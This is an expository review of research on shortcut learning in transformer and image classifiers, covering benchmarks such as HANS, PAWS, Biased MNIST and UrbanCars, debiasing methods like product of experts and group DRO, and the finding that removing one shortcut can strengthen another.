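# Removing several shortcuts at once from transformer models: methods, benchmarks and limits

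## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

A classifier trained on labelled examples can predict the right labels for reasons that have little to do with the task. A network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs may be responding to the grass, in which case it fails on a cow on a beach. Another network, meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia in its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the term *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails once an incidental correlation in those data no longer holds.

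Most work on removing shortcuts has dealt with one at a time, but photographs and sentences seldom contain only one misleading cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) criticized the usual datasets and methods for assuming that they do. Methods that tackle several shortcuts together now exist for transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models. Judging these methods requires a few definitions and a measure of how much a model relies on shortcuts, which an average score does not provide.

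### Word overlap in natural language inference

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which the literature often conflates. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the data between an incidental feature and the label. It leads to a *shortcut* only when a model bases its decisions on that link. The *core feature* is the one that determines the label, and which feature that is depends on the task. The water behind a duck, for example, is incidental to telling water birds from land birds but essential to classifying habitats.

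A text example is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model predicts whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and contains every word of it. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains every word of that hypothesis but does not imply it. The core feature is the meaning of the sentences, including who paid whom, and the shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

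These sentence pairs come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which also reports how often the rule holds in MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with about 393,000 training pairs. There, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies.

Standard training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), does nothing to discourage such a rule. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far a prediction on input xᵢ falls from the label yᵢ. No term in the formula depends on why a prediction is right. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, ERM tends towards the shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature, and a very large model can memorise the training examples that contradict the shortcut.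 *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss for a regression with one core and one spurious feature. This implies that relying on the spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part. The test is then *in-distribution*, meaning that it contains the same correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut scores well on it. An *out-of-distribution* test changes or breaks a correlation.

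Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the difference with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes in the training images, and nothing in those images marks shape as the feature the designers intended. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position.

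McCoy and colleagues built HANS, an out-of-distribution test for NLI. It has 10,000 template-generated sentence pairs for the word-overlap rule and 10,000 for each of two narrower versions of that rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, on MNLI, and it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the word-overlap pairs of HANS, it scored 95% where the correct answer was "yes" and 16% where it was "no". Guessing would give 50%, so 16% indicates that BERT was using a wrong rule, not merely lacking a skill. The "no" pairs were not inherently harder, since crowd workers who judged a sample of HANS scored 77% on them and 75% on the "yes" pairs.

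The result has held up. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with standard training scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs whose answer is "no". The stated uncertainty on the second figure is ±9.8 points, which is a reason to distrust small gains on this subset. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) applies HANS to newer transformers, using fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models.

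Word overlap can also distort comparisons between models. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, a rule based on overlap and the wording of negations reached 71.8% without any reasoning. Overlap also made Llama3-70B look better than it was relative to GPT-5.5, whose lead grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points on the items where overlap cannot help.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

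Average accuracy can be high even when a model relies on a shortcut and the test set contains some examples that expose it. The remedy is to divide the data into *groups*, each containing all examples with the same label and the same combination of incidental features. NLI with two labels and one incidental feature (high or low word overlap) has four groups. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Test pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
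|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hypothesis follows, high overlap | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Hypothesis does not follow, low overlap | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Hypothesis follows, low overlap | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Hypothesis does not follow, high overlap | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 40% here. That group makes up only 2.5% of the test pairs, so its 60% error rate lowers the average by just 1.5 points. On a test with equal numbers from all four groups, the same model would score about 79% instead of 95%.

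Gaps of about this size occur in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. Average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the incidental feature is gender, the same architecture scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. BERT, on MNLI pairs grouped by label and by the presence of negation words, scored 82.5% and 65.7%. All three models had at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group, so the gaps could not be detected from training accuracy, even when it was broken down by group.

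Worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups, so it doesn't separately measure the effect of an incidental feature that nobody thought of. It also depends on the mix of examples within each group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the proportions of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group, most of the methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy.

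### Where a shortcut can enter a transformer

A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words or parts of words) for text, or small square *patches* for an image. It represents each piece as a list of numbers, a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Its characteristic step is *attention*, which computes the new vector at position n as a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions, yₙ = Σₘ Aₘₙ xₘ, where the weights Aₘₙ are positive and add up to 1 for each n. In an example from *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025), the word "he" in a sentence about Harvey and Jonny should give a large weight to "Harvey", the person it refers to. For images, *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) notes that patches from the same object may have high attention values for one another. The network computes the weights from the input, so they differ between inputs.

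Training usually has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns a general task from a very large body of data. BERT, for example, was trained to fill in masked words and predict whether one sentence came after another. *Fine-tuning* then continues training on a smaller labelled set such as MNLI. A classification layer at the end of the model turns the learned features into a label. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) adds such a layer to Llama-2-7B and uses the last token's vector as the layer's input.

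A shortcut can therefore enter a model at more than one point. Attention may give most of the weight to background patches or repeated words, so that later layers receive little else. Or the features may contain what the task needs, but the last layer relies on the cue instead. McCoy and colleagues suspected something close to the second case in BERT. Other tests had indicated that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs in which the two swap places. They concluded that training on MNLI had not taught BERT how to use this distinction for inference. If they are right, retraining only the last layer on *frozen* (unchanged) features may work well. This method would fail if attention had already dropped the core feature, because the last layer would not receive it.

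### What a mitigation method must know in advance

Li and colleagues sort mitigation methods by the information they require, which matters because extra information makes the task easier. The most demanding methods need a *shortcut label* for every training example, which records the incidental feature the example contains. The shortcut label and the class label together determine the example's group, so a method can give rare groups more weight. A short program can label word overlap, but a person has to label photograph backgrounds, and *FairDropout* (2025) calls manual annotation prohibitively costly for large datasets because it requires task-specific expertise.

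Other methods require knowing only the *type* of shortcut. Someone who knows that backgrounds mislead a model can train it on images with swapped backgrounds, without annotating which image had which background. In both cases the shortcut is *named*, meaning that the person applying the method specifies what to remove. Any shortcut they don't specify is *unnamed*.

The remaining methods are given no description of the shortcut. Some rely on general regularisation or data augmentation. Others infer *pseudo-labels*. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as treating misclassified examples as members of a rare group. Li and colleagues put pseudo-labels in a separate category, but they belong here when methods are grouped by what a person must supply.

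A method described as needing no group labels may ignore them in training but still use them on the validation set, where its developers choose settings and decide when to stop training. In a study of image classifiers, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that these choices become unreliable when the validation set has very few examples from the rare groups. Even a method that never uses group labels must rely on some assumption, because the training data alone cannot show which of two equally predictive features is the core one.

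### Why several shortcuts are a different problem

MNLI contains a second cue, negation. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these pairs right without attending to meaning by adding a rule that a negation on one side means "no". Together, the two rules leave as few as 128 of the 261 pairs unexplained.

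Suppose a method makes word overlap useless during training. The model can still lower its average loss by relying more on negation, because the objective doesn't favour the meaning of the sentences over another convenient cue. This increased reliance on a remaining shortcut is called *shortcut amplification*. If word overlap were the only shortcut in the data, removing it would leave the core feature as the main thing to learn from. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists the interaction of coexisting shortcuts as an open problem that is harder when the shortcut is unknown.

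Having more than one shortcut also makes reliance harder to measure. Two cues with two values each, and two labels, make eight groups. If each cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples, independently of the other, both mislead in only 0.25% of examples. Worst-group accuracy is typically the accuracy on those few examples, and Li and colleagues point out that it gives little information about the groups where just one cue misleads. A separate *shortcut gap* for each cue measures how much accuracy changes when a tester alters that cue and leaves the other unchanged. The closer the gap is to zero, the less the model relies on that cue.

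Even a widening gap does not always mean that a model relies more on a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which the core feature and each shortcut add or subtract a fixed strength, and the prediction is correct when the total is positive. In an invented example, meaning has a strength of 2, overlap 2.5 and negation 1. For "I don't care" and "I care", overlap points to the wrong answer and negation to the right one, so the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the model is correct. Removing its reliance on negation lowers the total to −0.5. The model now fails on a group it used to get right because negation no longer offsets overlap, whose strength has not changed. Where both shortcuts mislead, the same removal raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. In Alavi's model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on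 particular groups.

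## Remedies designed for one shortcut, 2018 to 2022

Most of the methods that later work extends or tests date from 2018 to 2022, and nearly all of them target one shortcut. Text researchers usually built a weak model that could use only the shortcut, then used its predictions to correct the training of a stronger model. Image researchers more often rebalanced the groups, using shortcut labels or guesses at them.

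### Bias-only models for text

A *bias-only model* is a classifier that receives only the suspect feature. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a linear one for word overlap in NLI. Its five inputs include the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, but none records who did what to whom. If the model gives an example's correct label a high probability, the shortcut is enough to answer that example, while a low probability means that the shortcut misleads. The main model, for instance BERT, trains using these probabilities and then runs without the bias-only model at test time.

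Let pᵢ be the probability that the main model gives to the correct label of example i, and bᵢ the probability from the bias-only model. Standard training minimises −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ. *Sample reweighting* gives less weight to the examples that the shortcut solves:

−(1/n) Σ (1 − bᵢ) log pᵢ

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) describes a variant called the debiased focal loss, which raises the weight 1 − bᵢ to the power γ. A larger γ reduces the weight of easy examples more sharply.

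*Product of experts* changes the prediction that enters the loss and leaves the example weights unchanged. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If Pᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' label distributions for training example i, the combined prediction is softmax(log Pᵢ + log Bᵢ). The loss is the average of −log p̂ᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the combined probability of the correct label. Training updates only the main model.

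The table gives worked examples of both methods for a task with two labels. In the first two rows the main model gives neither label a higher probability, and in the last two it has come to give the correct label a fairly high one.

| Bias-only probability, correct label | Main model's probability, correct label | Reweighted loss | Combined probability | Product-of-experts loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
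| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

When the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined prediction is already good, so the main model gains little by learning the example. When the bias-only model gives it 0.1, the main model must give it 0.988 to bring the combined probability up to 0.9. Reweighting has no such effect. At the same pᵢ, its loss on the hard example is always nine times its loss on the easy one, and both shrink together as the main model improves.

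Clark and colleagues exposed a characteristic weakness in each method by adding artificial markers to MNLI and training a recurrent network (not a transformer). One marker ruled out a wrong label without identifying the right one. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so reweighting assigned nearly uniform weights. It reached 70.4% accuracy on a test with random markers, compared with 77.3% for product of experts and 68.1% with no correction.

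Product of experts did worse in another test, where a second token indicated whether the marker was reliable. The method assumes that, for a given label, the suspect feature is independent of the rest of the example, and the second token broke that assumption. The network learned to subtract the marker's influence in advance, and gave the marked label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unaffected network would give 33%. A variant with a learned weight on the bias-only model avoided this overcorrection.

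### Confidence regularisation

Both methods leave the main model with little to learn from examples that the shortcut solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed *confidence regularisation* to keep those examples in use. A "teacher" with the same architecture as the main model first goes through standard training. Its label probabilities tⱼ then replace the original labels as training targets, after a step that flattens them where the shortcut works:

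sⱼ = tⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−b)

The main model minimises the cross-entropy −Σⱼ sⱼ log Pⱼ between these softened targets and its probabilities Pⱼ. Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.98. With b = 0.9 the target for that label drops to about 0.60, and with b = 0.1 it drops only to 0.97. The main model therefore still learns the right answer to the easy example (b = 0.9), but with low confidence.

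### HANS and PAWS as tests of word overlap

HANS, the test set by McCoy and colleagues, covers two narrower rules besides general word overlap. A model using the *subsequence* rule answers "yes" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This is wrong for the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". A model using the *constituent* rule answers "yes" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, which is wrong for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". BERT scored 99% on subsequence pairs whose correct answer is "yes" and 4% on those whose correct answer is "no". For constituent pairs, it scored 98% and 16%. Since both rules are special cases of word overlap, HANS can't measure what happens to an unrelated shortcut.

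Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 100% on all six parts of the test. McCoy and colleagues then checked whether the improvement extended to sentence types missing from the added data. They left out passive sentences whose answer is "no" in one run and those whose answer is "yes" in another. BERT scored 0% on the missing type both times, which suggests it had learned to give every passive sentence the answer that passives had in its training data.

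*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning, and such pairs are rare in the usual training data. Of about 400,000 question pairs collected from the website Quora, only around 1,000 consist of identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. The researchers generated 108,463 pairs with high word overlap by swapping words within sentences and translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

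BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored over 90% on Quora's own test data but 33% on the Quora-based part of PAWS. Labelling every pair in that part a paraphrase would score about the same, since 31.3% of them are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85%. The architecture could evidently represent word order, but the original training data had seldom required it to.

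The methods based on a bias-only model aim for such gains without new examples of this kind. Utama and colleagues compared two of them on BERT-base, in percent correct:

| Training method | HANS, average | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 61.1 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 69.2 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

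The gain of about eight points on HANS leaves much of the problem unsolved. If a model still got every "yes" pair right, an average of 69% would mean only 38% on the "no" pairs, which is worse than guessing. The two methods differ mainly in their effects on other test sets. Product of experts lowered accuracy on MNLI's own test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularisation left it unchanged. On PAWS, product of experts corrected many more of the non-paraphrases but also rejected many true paraphrases.

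The weak result for confidence regularisation on PAWS is partly due to the training data. Overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the pairs, against 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets are therefore close to uniform and give the main model little to learn from. Reweighting, the simplest of the three methods, did well in the experiments by Clark and colleagues. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2%, ahead of product of experts at 67.9%, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI by 0.7 points. They noted high variance between runs.

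These experiments treated shortcuts separately. Utama and colleagues also addressed a second cue in MNLI, words in the hypothesis that reveal the label without the premise. They trained a separate model for each shortcut and tested it only against that shortcut, so they would have missed an increase in its reliance on the other. Such an increase was plausible because reweighting against word overlap puts the most weight on pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and a rule about negation correctly labels about half of those pairs in MNLI.

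### Image methods that use shortcut labels

A bias-only model is harder to build for images because a short list of numbers can't capture a background. The methods in this category start from shortcut labels, so the groups are known in advance.

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst group, max_g L_g(θ), instead of the average loss over all examples. Here L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high loss after every step, and updates the network on the weighted loss. It depends on preventing the network from fitting the training data too closely, for example through strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters. If the network fits every training group almost perfectly, the loss is near zero on all of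 them and changing the group weights has little effect. A simpler method, *group upweighting*, divides each example's loss by the size of its group and also needs such regularisation.

*Subsampling* (SUBG) discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then applies standard training. This removes the spurious correlation from the data, but the training set shrinks steeply as the number of cues grows. For example, in a dataset of 8,000 images with two equal classes and one cue that agrees with the label in 95% of images, the smallest group has 200 images, and subsampling keeps 800 in total. A second cue of the same strength, independent of the first within each class, reduces the smallest group to 10 images and the training set to 80.

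*Domain-independent training* (DI) keeps all the data. The network has a separate output layer for each value of the incidental feature, such as one for land backgrounds and one for water, and these layers share one set of features. Each image trains only the output layer for its own background, where background no longer helps to tell the classes apart. At test time the method adds up the scores from all the output layers, so test images don't need background labels. With several cues, each combination of values needs its own output layer, and some of these layers will have very few training images.

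*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), described earlier, retrains the last layer on a small dataset with equal group sizes. This takes little compute and requires shortcut labels only for that dataset.

### Image methods that guess the labels

Four other methods replace the shortcut labels with guesses, usually based on which examples another model gets wrong. These methods seem similar but make different assumptions.

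*Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains a main network alongside a companion network and assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. The companion minimises (1 − s^γ)/γ, where s is its probability for the correct label. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by s^γ. With the usual setting γ = 0.7, an example at s = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one at s = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the companion learns mostly from examples it already gets right and comes to rely on the easier feature. The main network then gives more weight to examples on which the companion has a high loss. The assumption can fail, because networks sometimes adopt a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the core feature (*Navigating Shortcuts*).

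*Just Train Twice* (JTT) runs standard training for a few epochs, collects the training examples the network gets wrong, and trains a new network with those examples repeated many times. It assumes that early mistakes identify examples from the rare groups. But blurred or mislabelled images also produce early mistakes, so JTT repeats them too.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL) starts from a reference network trained in the standard way. It searches for a way to split the training examples into two environments so that the same output from the reference network goes with different labels in the two environments as often as possible. A method such as group DRO then trains the main network on these environments. EIIL assumes that the reference network relies on the shortcut. If the reference network has mostly learned the core feature, the split will have little to do with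 any shortcut.

*DebiAN* alternates between training a classifier and training a second network, the discoverer. The discoverer divides the examples of each class into two sets so that the classifier does much better on one than on the other, and the classifier then trains to close the difference. DebiAN assumes that a large difference within a class comes from a shortcut and not from one set being harder. Because the discoverer continues to train as the classifier changes, it could in principle find a second shortcut after the first. When Li and colleagues tried all eight methods on images with two shortcuts, they found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

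### Four shortcuts at once in question answering

A text method can cover several shortcuts with several bias-only models, but it then needs a rule for combining them. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) proposes two. The first multiplies all their probabilities into the product of experts. The second averages them and uses the average in the debiased focal loss. Suppose there are two labels, and the word-overlap model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while the negation model gives it 0.1. The two cancel in the product, so the example counts as it would in standard training. The average is 0.5, which halves the example's weight if γ = 1. Either way, the example keeps more influence than it would if the method corrected for overlap alone.

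Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) chose a more permissive rule in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. Their main model, BERT-base, had to find the answer to a question in a passage. They also built four bias-only models. The first received only the question word, such as "when", the second only the sentence most similar to the question, and the third the passage without the question. The fourth was a very small network meant to catch other simple patterns.

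For each example x, βₖ(x) is the probability model k gives to the correct answer, or zero if the model's top answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues multiplied this by a factor for the whole dataset, Fₖ = 1 − (accuracy of model k)/(accuracy of the teacher), which is small for a shortcut that works on most of the data. The final score F(x) is the smallest of the four products. They used F(x) either to soften the teacher's targets, as in confidence regularisation, or to multiply the loss by 1 − F(x).

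Taking the smallest value means an example loses influence only if all four shortcuts solve it. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at least one shortcut solves 64.8% of the training examples and all four solve 23.2%. Suppressing every example that at least one shortcut solves would leave only about a third of the examples to learn from. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after training on Natural Questions.

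| Training method | Natural Questions | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 63.66 | 33.99 |
| Confidence regularisation, sentence similarity only | 58.32 | 34.28 |
| Debiased focal loss, average of four | 64.32 | 34.35 |
| Confidence regularisation, four combined by Wu and colleagues | 64.95 | 36.35 |

Covering four shortcuts was clearly better than covering only the strongest one, which lowered the score on the original data by more than five points. But some of the advantage comes from treating fewer examples as suspect. Confidence regularisation against the missing-question shortcut alone scored 35.96 on the other datasets, close to the 36.35 from covering all four, though it scored below standard training on Natural Questions. The teacher also matters, because the loss-weighting version lost its gain on the other datasets when Wu and colleagues replaced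 the teacher's probabilities with the original labels.

The gains also depended on the data. They were close to zero after training on NewsQA, where all four shortcuts solve only 1% of the examples, and small on a test set where the shortcuts still work. Accuracy on six new datasets is a demanding measure of general improvement, but none of the six isolates a single cue, so the experiment can't show whether reliance on any of the four shortcuts increased.

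### Biased MNIST

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built Biased MNIST, a dataset in which each cue can be examined separately. Every image is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. The seven cues are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each cue has ten possible values, one for each digit. A cue's value matches the digit 70% of the time in the training set and 10% of the time, which is chance, in the test set.

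The experiments used a small convolutional network for Biased MNIST and a ResNet-18, also convolutional, for CelebA, where gender was the only named cue. The scores are accuracy averaged over groups, with each group counted equally. On Biased MNIST, each method that needs shortcut labels received labels for one cue at a time, and its score is the mean over the seven choices of cue. Spectral decoupling, which needs no labels, penalises large outputs so that one dominant feature doesn't stop the network from learning others.

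| Method | Shortcut labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 |

Group DRO gained eight points with one cue and lost almost fifteen with seven. Shrestha and colleagues labelled one more cue at a time until all seven were labelled, and every method that used the labels scored below standard training at every step. Seven cues with ten values each have ten million combinations, so nearly all groups are empty and many of the rest contain a single image. A test on questions about photographs gave a similar result with UpDn, an attention-based network. Standard training scored 44.8%, while Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 19.4% with 133,328.

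LfF was the only method that clearly succeeded on Biased MNIST, but it still misclassified more than 40% of the images, and it did worse than standard training on CelebA. It was also sensitive to its settings. With the usual γ = 0.7, it reached 86% on the rarest CelebA group but did badly on the others, and its best overall result came with γ = 0.1. The CelebA figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

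For each cue, Shrestha and colleagues also compared accuracy on images where the cue matches the digit with accuracy on the rest. With group upweighting and group DRO, the difference was small for the cue the method was given and large for the other cues. This is early evidence that gains on one shortcut don't carry over to shortcuts the method isn't given. It doesn't show that these methods amplify reliance on the other shortcuts, because that would require a comparison with standard training on the same cues.

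Digit position was an exception, with differences of only 2.2 to 8.7 points. The researchers suspected that a plain convolutional network cannot easily use position, so they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates. The differences rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. Transformers normally receive the position of every patch or word as input, so they lack the plain network's protection against this cue.

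## The 2023 finding that removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues found that some methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another, a pattern they called the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. They compared the methods with standard training cue by cue, which the Biased MNIST experiments had not done. The pattern appeared both on UrbanCars, an image collection they composed themselves and whose two cues they controlled, and on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where they found a cue that no researcher had planted.

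### UrbanCars and its three gaps

The task in UrbanCars is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a scene behind them. Li and colleagues cut the cars and objects out of existing datasets and pasted them onto photographs of places. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. The country scenes are forest, field and desert roads, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

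In the training images, the background and the object each match the car's label with a probability of 0.95. The two matches are independent for a given label, so each group's share is the product of its two probabilities. The last column lists the image counts from *GRIT* (2025), which uses the same dataset.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Images per car type |
|---|---|---:|---:|
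| Matches | Matches | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Misleads | Matches | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Misleads | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

Both cues mislead in only 20 of the 8,000 training images, so a network could get all 20 wrong and still reach 99.75% training accuracy. In the validation and test sets, every combination is equally common. Li and colleagues report 500 images in each of these sets and *GRIT* reports 1,000, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points.

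In-distribution accuracy weights the test accuracy of each group by that group's share of the training data:

A = 0.9025 A₀ + 0.0475 A_B + 0.0475 A_O + 0.0025 A_BO

A₀ is the accuracy where both cues match, A_B where only the background misleads, A_O where only the object misleads, and A_BO where both mislead. The three shortcut gaps are differences from the average A: A_B − A for the background, A_O − A for the object and A_BO − A for both. *Sebra* (2025) uses the same three measures and defines equivalents for CelebA, with age and gender as the cues.

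A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.6% in-distribution accuracy. Its gaps were −15.3 points for the background, −11.2 for the object and −69.2 for both, so it classified 82.3% of images correctly when only the background was mismatched, 86.4% when only the object was, and 28.4% when both were. Solving the formula for A₀ gives an accuracy of about 99.2% on images where both cues matched.

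Worst-group accuracy normally reflects only images where both cues mislead, so it can rise while reliance on one cue appears to get worse. When Li and colleagues gave domain-independent training the background labels alone, accuracy on those images rose from 29.3% to 69.5%, but the object gap widened from −11.3 to −27.0.

### Why the joint gap exceeds the other two combined

The separate gaps add up to 26.5 points, much less than the joint gap of 69.2. A weighted vote can produce this pattern. In an invented example, the background and the object each add 1 to the total when they match the label and subtract 1 when they don't. The car's own shape adds 2.5 in 30% of images, 1.5 in 40% and 0.5 in 20%. In the remaining 10%, the car resembles the other type, and its shape subtracts 0.5. The network is right when the total is positive.

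| Weight of background | Weight of object | Both match | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

With equal weights, a single misleading cue lowers accuracy only slightly because the other cue cancels it, and the car's shape determines the answer. When both cues mislead, the shape must outweigh their combined 2 points, which it does in only 30% of images. Accuracy therefore drops from the first column by 10, 10 and 70 percentage points, close to the pattern in the ResNet-50.

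Suppose a method stops the network from using the background, and the network doubles the object's weight in response. Accuracy falls from 90% to 30% on images where only the object is misleading, which is shortcut amplification. Accuracy stays at 30% on images where both cues are misleading, so worst-group accuracy doesn't change.

The middle row reproduces the effect from Alavi's linear model. The object's weight is still 1, but accuracy in cases where only the object is misleading drops to 70% because the background no longer offsets the object.

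### Shortcut labels for one cue or for both

Four of the methods need shortcut labels, and Li and colleagues tested each of them with labels for one cue at a time and then for both. All of these runs used ResNet-50, and each figure is the average of six runs. The labels also determined when training stopped, which changed the results for standard training by less than a point.

| Method | Cues labelled | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
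|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
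| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

When given labels for only one cue, every method narrowed the gap for that cue and widened the gap for the other. The most extreme case was subsampling with object labels, which had a background gap of −60.2, compared with −15.4 for standard training under the same stopping rule.

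The small training set probably contributes to this, since balancing the object against the label leaves only 800 images. The background is as predictive as before, matching the label in about 95% of them, but only about 40 images now break that pattern, down from 400. The network also has a tenth as many cars from which to learn the core feature.

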